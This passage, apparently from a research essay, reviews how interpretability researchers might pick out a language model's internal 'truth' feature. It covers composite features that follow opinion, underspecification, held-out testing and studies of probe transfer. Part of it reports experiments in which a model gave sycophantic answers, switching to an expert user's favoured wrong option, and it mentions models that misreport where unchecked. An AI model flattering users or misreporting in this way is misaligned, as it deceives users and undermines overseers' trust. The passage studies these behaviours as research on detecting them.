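The probe is right whenever a question resolves and follows opinion whenever one doesn't, though it has no rule for telling the two kinds of question apart. A probe with weights 1 and 0 would follow truth alone and score 0 on the last two rows. Both probes are equally accurate on resolved questions, and it is hard to see why training or chance would produce the second rather than the first. Real models won't be this tidy, but the example shows that a composite of truth and opinion can behave this way without such a rule.

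Some composites also have simple descriptions. It is useful for a model trained on human writing to represent what a well-informed writer would eventually say. Such writers report an interest-rate decision correctly once it has been published, but they keep repeating the prevailing opinion on questions that never resolve. A feature that tracks what they would say therefore behaves like C, and it may well be easier for a model to represent than truth.

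An experiment by Canavan and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. They mixed solutions to school maths problems with normative political statements, hoping that probes would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the politics. Some of the methods that used no labels, or only labels from an easier task, separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Yet these methods were all about as confident about the political statements as about the maths. Those political scores may have come from something other than truth, as in the last two rows of the table, or the model may represent some political opinions as plain facts. Canavan and colleagues also warn that the mixture was unrealistic, which let some methods tell the two kinds of text apart.

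Simplicity is therefore a reason to give some composites low odds before seeing any outcomes. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the composites that seem most likely to occur, and seeing more outcomes does not change the odds of those composites relative to truth.

### Underspecification

Composites are one example of a common problem in machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on new data from the same source. They argue that this is normal for modern systems, and that such predictors can behave very differently when the data change.

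Their simplest case is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early data determine this growth rate, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 1.1 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.1 per day. In a population of a million, the number of people infected at once peaks at about 150,000 with the first pair and about 4,000 with the second.

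D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so the model was exactly right, but they still found pairs of parameter values that fitted the early data identically and forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program happened to start. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other kinds of evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, which help to estimate D. For truth features, the counterpart would be evidence about how the language model computes its answers.

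A second example is closer to choosing from a list. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a program that predicts a trait from someone's genes can use any one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 predictors of the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants, and fitted them to data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British participants. On participants the researchers classed as non-British, performance varied far more, and a predictor's rank in the British group barely predicted its rank in the non-British group (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Predictors built with the standard method for choosing variants did slightly better than the others in the British group but no better in the non-British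 group.

This result is discouraging for anyone who plans to pick the best of many good candidates by a small margin. It applies less to a list that also contains bad candidates, because the 1,000 predictors were nearly tied by design. Outcomes can still rule out a candidate that is right only half the time, but they are much less useful for ranking the rest.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the wrong predictor scores better. They cite a skin cancer diagnosis program that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which contains information the photograph may lack, so the most accurate program on those photographs had to use them. Likewise, a composite that scores dramatic claims low could beat T on resolved questions, and collecting more outcomes would then make researchers more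 confident in the wrong candidate.

### Holding out whole kinds of question

Testing more questions of the same kind can't distinguish T from a feature that matches it on that kind, but testing questions of another kind may. D'Amour and colleagues use two "stress tests" based on this idea. One splits the test data into groups and compares performance across them, and the other measures performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way.

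To apply this procedure to truth features, researchers would sort the answered questions into kinds, such as interest rates, elections, medical trials, court rulings and archaeological finds. They would choose a candidate feature using some of these kinds, then test whether it still separates true from false on a kind that played no part in the choice. The whole kind has to be held out because, if researchers instead set aside a random fifth of all questions, every kind will appear in both the selection and test sets, and a composite that works for those kinds will pass the test.

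Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work shows how testing a new kind of statement can expose a failure. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes looked very accurate. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. Testing thousands more statements without negations would not have revealed this failure.

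How much should passing such a test raise our confidence? Suppose that before testing, the odds that the chosen candidate is a general truth feature are 1 to 4. A general feature passes on a new kind with probability 0.95, since it may occasionally fail through noise or because the model knows too little. A candidate that isn't general passes with probability 0.5, because it may happen to work for that kind too. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9:

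| Kinds passed | Odds that the feature is general | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.48 to 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.90 to 1 | 47% |
| 3 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| 4 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 6.2 to 1 | 86% |

A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so it outweighs three passes. After four passes and one failure, the odds are about 1 to 3.

The result is sensitive to these assumed pass rates. If a feature that isn't general passes with probability 0.8, five passes raise the odds only to about 3 to 5. The test therefore works best on kinds where a feature that tracks a likely alternative to truth would fail. Canavan and colleagues provide some evidence about which kinds these are. When they added a sentence saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.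 Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so these are easier tests to pass. To find out whether a candidate follows opinion, researchers should hold out questions on which most people turned out to be wrong.

A kind of question that makes one candidate feature fail may not make another fail. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network with random internal weights and found that a small shift in the data could triple the error of one version while barely affecting another that had been equally accurate. So when a candidate passes a test designed to catch a different one, that is only weak evidence that it tracks truth.

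### Independence and resemblance

Multiplying by 1.9 five times assumes that the five results are independent, given what sort of feature the candidate is. But questions about interest rates, mortgage rates and bond yields are nearly the same kind of question, so a composite that works for one will almost certainly work for the others. If every candidate either passes all five kinds or fails all five, five passes give no more evidence than one, and the odds are about 1 to 2 instead of 6 to 1.

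The same problem arises within a kind, because one surprising election can settle dozens of questions at once. Prophet Arena averages about 53 propositions per event. A standard formula for clustered data adjusts for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between their results. With 200 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 200 questions carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. In the example in which A won 8 of 10 disagreements, all eight wins might concern a single unexpected decision by the Bank of England, and they would then be closer to one win than to eight.

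Even if the five kinds are independent, researchers can only hold out kinds of questions that have answers. A composite that departs from truth only on questions without answers will therefore pass all of these tests as often as T does. The calculation above doesn't account for such a composite because it uses a pass rate of 0.5 for every feature that isn't general.

The correction is to split the 4 in the odds of 1 to 4 into two parts. Patchy features, which work for some kinds and not others, get 3 and pass with probability 0.5. Composites that follow truth on everything with an answer get 1 and therefore pass with probability 0.95. After five passes, the odds of general to composite to patchy are 1 to 1 to about 0.12. The candidate is then general with probability 1/2.12, or 47%, instead of 86%. Further passes bring this closer to 50%, but never above it.

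This ceiling depends entirely on how likely such composites were at the start. If they started at 0.1 instead of 1, with patchy features at 3.9, five passes would bring the probability to about 80%, and the ceiling would be 91%. So holding out kinds of question can deal with patchy features, which leaves the question of whether a model is likely to treat answerable and unanswerable questions differently. For most subjects, there is no obvious reason it would. The most likely exceptions are subjects where people write differently when nobody can check what they say, and systems that misreport only where nobody checks.

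Suppose a candidate has passed on elections, court rulings and medical trials, and the target questions are about the composition of dark matter. The passes count for more if one of those kinds of question resembles the target questions in the reasoning it requires, the language it uses and the parts of the model's knowledge it depends on. Ben-David and colleagues' measure is a partial check on this resemblance. If candidates disagree on 5% of the questions in every held-out kind but on 40% of the target questions, the target questions distinguish between the candidates in a way that none of the tests did. Similar rates of disagreement are less informative, because the candidates may disagree for different reasons on the two sets.

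Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to weight a few target answers against a much larger number of source answers. The target answers should get more weight when the divergence between source and target is greater. The target questions here have no answers, but the same reasoning favours using answered questions as close to them as possible, even if there are only a few dozen. For the question about British inflation in 2022, the closest answered questions are probably those about what happened when a policy was given to some people or places at random and withheld from others. Answering them means working out what the policy caused, which questions about elections and quarterly growth figures never directly require.

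## Arguments that a model represents truth in one way across subjects

A few dozen answered questions about policy experiments may be enough to choose a feature for the inflation question if the model represents truth in the same way for every subject, but even thousands may not help if the representation differs by subject.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe two extremes when they set out their uniformity standard. At one extreme, a single direction at a single layer represents truth for every sentence. At the other, no direction represents truth consistently even within a narrow subject, so resolved questions about interest rates might not help us choose a feature for questions about mortgage rates.

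They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because its purpose is to make the representation useful to people. A model could track truth differently in different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to find them. So a lack of uniformity does not show that a model fails to track truth. Uniformity would be convenient, but that is no reason to expect it.

What counts as reading truth "in the same way" also depends on the available tools. Herrmann and Levinstein mention that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex. If researchers had a rule for which layer to read for each sentence, a probe that followed it everywhere could be highly uniform. Researchers selecting by outcomes would then have to treat the whole rule as the candidate, and the rule would have to specify in advance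 which layer to read for a counterfactual question.

### Accuracy helps predict text

Burns expected models to have a truth feature mainly because it would help them predict text. Suppose a prompt contains several questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then one more question of the same kind. A very good text predictor should continue with another correct answer if it has the knowledge to work it out. To do so, it must detect that the earlier answers were correct. Models already do something similar with sentiment, since an angry first paragraph makes an angry second one more likely. Burns expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment.

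The argument for one feature across all subjects also requires that accuracy in one subject predict accuracy in others. This is plausible for encyclopaedias, where an edition that gets chemistry right probably gets geography right too. It is less plausible for someone like an economist who is careful about inflation but credulous about medicine. A model trained on a lot of text by such people would predict that text better with a separate signal for each subject.

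A feature for "fits this speaker" would also be useful in every subject, so the argument from usefulness supports it at least as well as it supports a feature for truth. In making the argument, Burns described truth as something the model infers about the speaker. In his example, the speaker is always right, so the correct answer is also what this kind of speaker would say. For a conspiracy theorist the two differ, and what he would say better predicts the next sentence.

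Burns answered that researchers could prompt the model to give some weight to the possibility that a truthful, superhuman speaker wrote the text. Working out what is true would then help the model predict the text. That might work, but no such speaker contributed to the training text, so the model would have to extrapolate from human writers.

Burns also raised the problem that a language model might have an excellent internal picture of an economy without ever computing whether a particular English sentence about it is true. He compared this to MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games better than any person and has superhuman concepts with no connection to language. One commenter on his proposal was more concerned about this problem than about competing truth-like features, especially once human writing no longer ties a model's beliefs to sentences. Burns thought the problem was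 solvable, because it should be much easier to make a model compute whether a sentence is true than to make it output the answer, and a probe needs only the computation.

### One direction is cheaper than many

A shared direction also takes fewer weights than separate ones. In GPT-J, whose activations have 4,096 entries, twenty separate truth directions would take 81,920 weights, while a shared one would take 4,096. But that saves only around 0.001% of GPT-J's about six billion weights.

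The larger benefit of sharing one truth direction across subjects is in the parts of the model that use it. For example, a model with a shared direction can learn just once to rely less on a speaker who has made a false claim. If it had twenty separate directions, it would have to learn this twenty times, each time from a fraction of the examples.

This shows which design would be most efficient for a model built from scratch, but training makes small changes to what is already there, as the commenter who thought there could be an enormous number of truth-like features pointed out. Before truth becomes useful, a model may already have grouped facts in other ways, for example by which political party accepts them. It can then combine these groups instead of building something new. A weighted sum of directions is itself a direction, so the result could look like a single truth feature. However,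 training would set a group's weight only if the truth of its claims had affected how well the model predicted text. A group of claims that nobody ever confirms or refutes might keep whatever weight it happened to have.

Even if economy produces a single feature, that feature may not be truth. Under Burns's post, the commenter who worried about knowledge without language argued that the core question is whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode than "minimize loss", which means using everything the model knows to produce whichever answer training rewards. If a single direction represents truth, reporting it is much simpler than calculating which answer would look true. The commenter was much less clear on why sentences about things people don't understand would have such a simple representation, but still gave the hypothesis better than even odds, at least for some time past human level.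 Burns wasn't sure how much the two of them disagreed.

The essay *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* gives a reason to expect that simplicity instead favours predicting human answers over answering honestly. It compares how many bits it takes to specify each method, given a model's internal stock of conclusions. An honest answerer needs a full translation from the model's internal language into English. A predictor of human answers only has to look for conclusions of the form "the human gives this answer to this question", and can treat the question as a string of characters without understanding it. The honest answerer therefore starts out more complex, and the essay goes on to consider whether a further condition would offset those extra bits. If the predictor really is simpler, simplicity favours a feature that works the same way in every subject but follows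 human opinion.

### Arguments that mix subjects

People often combine facts and values in a single argument:

1. If raising rates cost jobs without lowering inflation, the Bank was wrong to raise them.
2. Raising rates cost jobs without lowering inflation.
3. So the Bank was wrong to raise them.

Line 2 is about causes and line 3 is about what the Bank should have done. The argument is valid, which usually means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. A reasoner who infers line 3 from lines 1 and 2 therefore seems to need one status that all three can have.

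In 1997 the philosopher Christine Tappolet argued against alethic pluralism, the view that truth is a different property in different subjects. In the version Edwards (2009) describes, people have one concept of truth and one word for it, but the property behind the word may differ between claims about the material world and moral claims. As Strollo (2026) puts it in *Strong Alethic Pluralism and the Fragmentation of Logical Validity*, the difficulty for pluralists is to say which property a valid argument preserves when its premises and conclusion do not share a truth property.

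Tappolet considered three replies pluralists could make. They could deny that arguments that mix subjects are valid, which is hard to believe. They could stop defining validity as the preservation of truth. Or they could accept that valid arguments preserve some general property, but that property would then seem to be truth, and the separate truth properties would be redundant.

JC Beall replied with an idea from logics with more than two truth values. In these logics, some values are "designated", meaning good enough to assert, and an argument is valid if designated premises guarantee a designated conclusion. A pluralist could designate both the factual and the moral kind of truth. *Truth Pluralism and Many-valued Logics* (2000) disputes this solution. The usual complaint is that being designated is just general truth under another name.

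In *Truth as One and Many* (2009), Michael Lynch accepts a general truth property but denies that it makes the subject-specific ones redundant. On his view, truth is a role, roughly that of being what we aim at when we form beliefs. Different properties fill the role in different subjects, much as springs and quartz crystals can both keep time. A valid argument preserves the general property, which is having some property that fills the role.

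This dispute is about the concept of truth and the property it picks out, and neither position settles how a neural network stores truth. Lynch's view, in which truth has one role but a different mechanism in each subject, resembles the worst arrangement for choosing a truth feature by outcomes. Suppose a model represents the truth of causal claims on one axis and the truth of evaluative claims on another. A later layer could read line 2 from the causal axis and line 1 from the evaluative axis, then write line 3 to the evaluative axis. The model would get the argument right, but a probe that read only the causal axis would be useless for judging whether the conclusion is true.

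Arguments that combine claims from different subjects strengthen the case for a common format, because it requires fewer conversions. If a model encodes truth in twenty ways, one per subject, and combines claims from any two subjects, it could need a separate conversion for each ordered pair, or 20 × 19 = 380. With a common format, it needs only 40, one into the format and one out of it for each subject. This is some reason to expect a model that often combines subjects to develop a common format at some layer. But models can also reason by writing out intermediate conclusions and reading them back, in which case English already provides a common format.

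Even if a model uses a common format across subjects, that format might represent something other than truth, because valid arguments preserve other properties too. If the premises are true within a novel, so is the conclusion, and a perfectly consistent economist who accepts the premises also accepts the conclusion. A model following an argument in a textbook could track whether the author is committed to each line without representing whether any of the lines is true.

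### A small model that learns a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how training could produce a truth direction. It starts from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict what comes next.

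They looked for this pattern in news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event mentioned was real. Of the events the annotators were certain about, they marked about 2.1% as false. If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair would be false 0.044% of the time. In pairs from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often. This is weaker support than it may appear, because such labels usually record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a merger and a share sale both collapsed would contain two "false" events but no false statements.

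The group then built an artificial world in which they could control the pattern. Each training text has four parts: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France Paris Spain Madrid". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the researchers draw both at random. When there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether a text is of the correct kind reduces the model's average loss on the last part by

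H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit when half the texts are correct, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. So tracking truth helps only a little when falsehoods are rare.

Their simplest model has one layer. In the course of training, it learns to add certain terms to its activations when it reads each word:

- "France" adds −France and +Paris.
- "Paris" adds +France and −Paris.
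- "Rome" adds +Italy and −Rome.

The terms cancel after "France Paris", completely if they have equal weights, but all four remain after "France Rome". The activation vector is therefore longer after a false statement than after a true one.

At this stage, a linear probe can't use the difference, because its score for a pair is the sum of one number for the subject and another for the attribute. The scores for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" therefore add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so no threshold can put both true pairs above both false ones.

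The next step is normalisation, in which the model divides its activations by their overall length. Some of the activations are the same for every text, such as a signal for the position of the word, and dividing by a smaller length leaves this shared part larger. A probe that reads the shared part can then separate true from false for every subject at once. In this simplified calculation, the shared part and all the weights equal 1, and "Ruritania" is a country whose capital never appeared in training:

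| Text | Terms left over | Squared length | Shared part after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | none | 1 | 1.00 |
| France Rome | −France, +Paris, +Italy, −Rome | 5 | 0.45 |
| Ruritania Rome | +Italy, −Rome | 3 | 0.58 |

Normalisation also makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true pair. After a false pair, as in "France Rome Spain", the leftover +Paris is as strong as the correct +Madrid, so the model predicts both equally.

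In training, the model memorises the facts within a few steps, and the truth direction emerges more slowly. In the simplest model, the direction emerged even when every training text was true. But when Ravfogel and colleagues also let the model learn which words to attend to, training on true texts alone taught it to ignore the earlier pair, and it could no longer handle false texts. This more realistic version needs some false texts in training to learn to check the earlier pair.

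The result gives some support to the idea that a model represents truth in one way across subjects, because normalisation treats every subject alike. However, in the artificial data the second attribute is reliable exactly when the first is, whatever the two subjects are. Text by an economist who is careful about inflation but credulous about medicine would weaken that link, and the result from the small model doesn't show whether a shared direction would still emerge.

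The last row of the table gives one example of how this mechanism handles a question that no text answers. The model has no capital stored for Ruritania, so nothing cancels, and "Ruritania Paris" gets the same 0.58 as "Ruritania Rome". A middling score for every answer would be sensible when the model has no information about the question.

The inflation question is different because many writers have given a view on it. In the artificial world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. If most economists in the training text wrote that an earlier rise would have lowered the peak, that claim would get a high score, like "France Paris", whether or not the economists were right.

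Large models can work out answers as well as look up stored facts. For example, they can add two numbers whose sum appears in no training text. The mechanism should work for any answer that a model computes before it reads the proposed one. A model can't look up the answer to a forecasting question either, so a candidate feature that does well on questions recorded before their outcomes must depend on something the model has worked out. But that could still be what a well-informed writer would eventually say, which on the inflation question is only the prevailing opinion.

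### How well do truth probes transfer?

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), trained probes on one set of simple statements and found that the probes often worked on others. They also made a model treat false statements as true by changing its activations along a truth direction. Herrmann and Levinstein regard such interventions as a way to test another of their requirements, which they call use, that a belief has to influence what the model produces. But they cite the same work as weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction for statements such as "Paris is in France" differed from the direction for their negations.

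In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu and colleagues trained probes on more than 40 datasets. Adding more varied datasets improved performance on new tasks more than adding examples did. Variety may have helped by preventing a probe from relying on quirks of a particular dataset, but it would not prevent a probe from relying on something all the datasets share.

Bao and colleagues tested several kinds of transfer separately, using training statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols, inventors and Spanish translations. They first checked that their probes were detecting something the model had learned, by comparing the trained Llama 3.1 8B with a version whose weights were random. On the trained model, all four types of probe separated true from false statements about animals perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. With random weights, the AUROC was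 between 0.50 and 0.58.

Bao and colleagues then trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with the smallest Llama 2 model. They succeeded on four topics with Llama 3.1 8B, on five with the 70-billion-parameter version, and on all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions. The four types of probe performed almost equally well on the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute earlier failures with negation to the models rather than the probes.

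These counts used a low threshold for success, since any AUROC above 0.5 qualified. The negated statements contained the same facts as the affirmative ones, so they tested the probes on new wording rather than new subjects. The probes also passed on every topic when statements were joined by "and" or "or", but both halves of each statement came from the same topic. A better test of the argument from mixed reasoning would join halves from different topics, such as claims about a city and a chemical symbol, or a fact and a value judgement.

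In the test most relevant to selection by outcomes, Bao and colleagues applied probes trained on the simple statements to exam and trivia questions. They took 50 exam questions from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. For each trivia question, they had the model generate 20 answers and used the probes to judge them. They report that the probes generalised to a high degree and that the probes' confidence was well calibrated on some of the tasks. A direction learned from six narrow topics evidently carries over to many others, at least in a capable model.

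But all of these questions have an accepted answer, so the results can't distinguish a direction for "true" from one for "widely accepted". Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that earlier probing work found in language models as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. Exam questions rarely separate that kind of consistency from truth, because most of what people write about them is correct.

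## Evidence for separate truth features in separate domains

Truth probes don't always transfer as well as they did in those experiments. Several groups have found that a probe fails when the task changes, and some conclude that models have no general truth feature.

The domain-specific hypothesis is that a model has several truth-like features, each of which separates true from false claims in its own subject and does little better than guessing elsewhere. In the strong version, these are the model's only truth features, while in a weaker version it also has a general one. If the strong version is right, a feature chosen on resolved questions about interest rates will work only on very similar questions. If the weaker version is right, the model has a feature that works in every subject, but choosing on those resolved questions may pick out a different one.

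### Fragmented belief

Philosophers have proposed something similar for people. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis wrote that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis thought he could hold all three because his beliefs were divided into separate fragments that guided him in different situations, so he never used all three at once.

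Robert Stalnaker argued in *Inquiry* (1984) that a person can be in several belief states at once, each consistent, and that combining them takes work. This helps explain how people can learn from a deduction whose premises they already believed. Andy Egan added in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that such fragmentation can be useful to anyone with unreliable sources of information, because a mistake in one fragment doesn't immediately spread to the others. A model that learns from error-filled text presumably has unreliable sources too.

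However, fragmented belief is not quite the same as separate truth features. Lewis's fragments conflicted about the layout of one town, whereas features for economics and medicine need not conflict about anything. A model could have consistent beliefs and still encode their truth differently in each subject, or it could use a single encoding for beliefs that contradict each other.

### Negation and the two-axis reply

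Levinstein and Herrmann found that accuracy on common facts fell sharply when the statements contained "not", which was early evidence against a general truth feature. The model may instead have one truth feature for affirmative statements and another for negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered a different explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth takes up two dimensions of the activation space. One axis is general and separates true from false whether or not a statement contains a negation. The other depends on polarity, meaning that it reverses when the statement contains "not". A simplified example shows how a probe can go wrong:

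| Statement | General axis | Polarity axis | Score with weights 1 and 2 | Score with weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The two axes always agree on affirmative statements, so training a probe on those alone does not favor the general axis. A probe with weight 1 on the general axis and weight 2 on the other gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Adding negated statements to the training data solves the problem. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found is therefore compatible with a general truth feature, and on this account the training data caused it.

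### Skills and subjects

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues tested probes across many question-answering datasets, a larger change than negating a claim, which leaves its subject the same. According to the summary in *Correctness Is a Direction*, the probes transferred between tasks that needed a similar skill, such as recalling facts, but failed on tasks of a different type. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness.

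If the truth features differ by skill, choosing selection questions on the right subject isn't enough. The interest-rate and inflation questions are both about the Bank of England, but they need different skills.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), questions about short passages (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic (SVAMP) and longer word problems (GSM8K). One model answered each question, a second model judged whether the answer was correct, and a probe learned to predict that judgment from the first model's activations at the end of its answer. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the results for two other small models were similar.

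Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge sets, but not to or from the biology and maths sets. To explain this, the group compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, were above 0.7. Across all pairs, similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well a probe kept its performance on the other task, so it accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

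Cosines just below 0.5 correspond to an angle of a little over 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" is too strong a word for them. These activations have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore suggest some real overlap.

The group also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Most pairs shared less than 15% of their non-zero positions. But when several activations carry the same information, this penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can read the same information from different positions. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues' eye-pressure predictors could rely on any of several genetic variants that occur together.

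The transfer failures are better evidence. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. The best weighted combination they found of the six single-task directions also did worse than that probe, even though they used the seventh task's answers to set the weights. A system that routed each input among 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

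They also tried to make the probes safe to use on a new task by setting cautious thresholds. The goal was to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 34% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 24% |

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from errors on examples with known answers. In the worst fifth of cases, the ordinary threshold accepted at least 69% of wrong answers. The most cautious method avoided that by rejecting three quarters of the right answers. Someone using a probe on questions that never resolve could not tell which of these situations they were in.

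These results should be read with some caution because the probes classified the model's own answers. A probe can do this by detecting that a question is hard, and what makes a biology question hard may have little to do with what makes a sum hard. Some of the failures could therefore reflect separate signs of difficulty rather than separate truth features.

### A direction that works everywhere may be a sum

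Azizian and colleagues also trained a single probe on all seven tasks. Its one direction did nearly as well on each task as the probe specialised for that task. This result doesn't contradict the strong version of the hypothesis.

Suppose a model encodes truth about economics on one axis, medicine on a second and history on a third, and each axis is 0 for claims about the other subjects. A probe with weights 1, 1 and 0 scores every true claim about economics or medicine as 1 and every false one as −1. If the test covers only those two subjects, it looks like a general truth probe. But it is just the sum of two subject-specific features, so it scores every claim about history as 0. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of the seven specialised probes worked about as well as training on all seven tasks together.

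### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two sides in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that a model contains truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in a single domain. On this view, a general direction can exist even if a direction trained on one domain fails to transfer, because the training may not have found it. Domain-specific directions can also exist alongside one that transfers.

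Their main dataset covers five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | It is not wrong to tell a jury the correct information |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four kinds, making the false ones by altering true ones. The group built the ethical claims from 4,000 short descriptions of actions in an existing benchmark, adding a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong" to each. They ran all the claims through Llama-3.3-70B and trained probes on its activations at layer 33, averaged over the response.

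Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and probes trained on any one of the five kinds also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. A sum of separate features can't explain this, since the probe wasn't trained on any empirical claims.

The scores may be slightly inflated because the group chose the layer and type of probe that transferred best among these same datasets. Many of the false claims also came from inserting "not" into a true one, so wording that the datasets share could raise a probe's scores. Shared wording is less likely to explain transfer to and from the ethical items, which have a different format.

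Ying and colleagues then tested two kinds of lying. To collect sycophantic lies, they recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions from science and maths exams, then asked again after introducing the user as an expert, such as someone with a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, who favoured a particular option. The model switched to the user's option 8.5% of the time, and they counted these switches as lies. For comparison, they used cases in which the same expert favoured the model's original answer to the same question.

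The other kind is expectation-inverted lying. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. The group counted the true statements as lies because they go against what the user asked for.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. But when Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe. They take this as confirmation that general truth directions exist.

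The five kinds of truth support that conclusion better than the lying does. No single-domain probe worked on everything, so the joint probe could be a sum of specific features. The labels for expectation-inverted lying also cause a problem. A probe that followed literal truth would score 0 on that dataset, so a joint probe that scores well there has to treat "Paris is the capital of France" as honest in an ordinary conversation and dishonest after a request for lies. That may be what a lie detector needs, but it isn't a feature for whether Paris is the capital of France. (The original probes' 0.55 wasn't evidence of literal truth either, because reversing the labels would only turn it into 0.45.)

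### When do two probes point the same way?

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension of the activation space equally. Ying and colleagues' activations have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all of their variation is along fewer than 200. A probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its scores, yet they can dominate the cosine. The group therefore used a weighted version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B:

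similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each activation varies and how activations vary together. If Σ is the identity matrix, which treats all dimensions alike, the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

Suppose probe A has weights (1, 3) and probe B has weights (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. If the two activation dimensions are independent, with variances of 100 and 1, the top of the formula is 100 − 9 = 91 and the bottom is 100 + 9 = 109, so the weighted similarity is 0.83. The probes' outputs mostly agree because both depend mainly on the first dimension.

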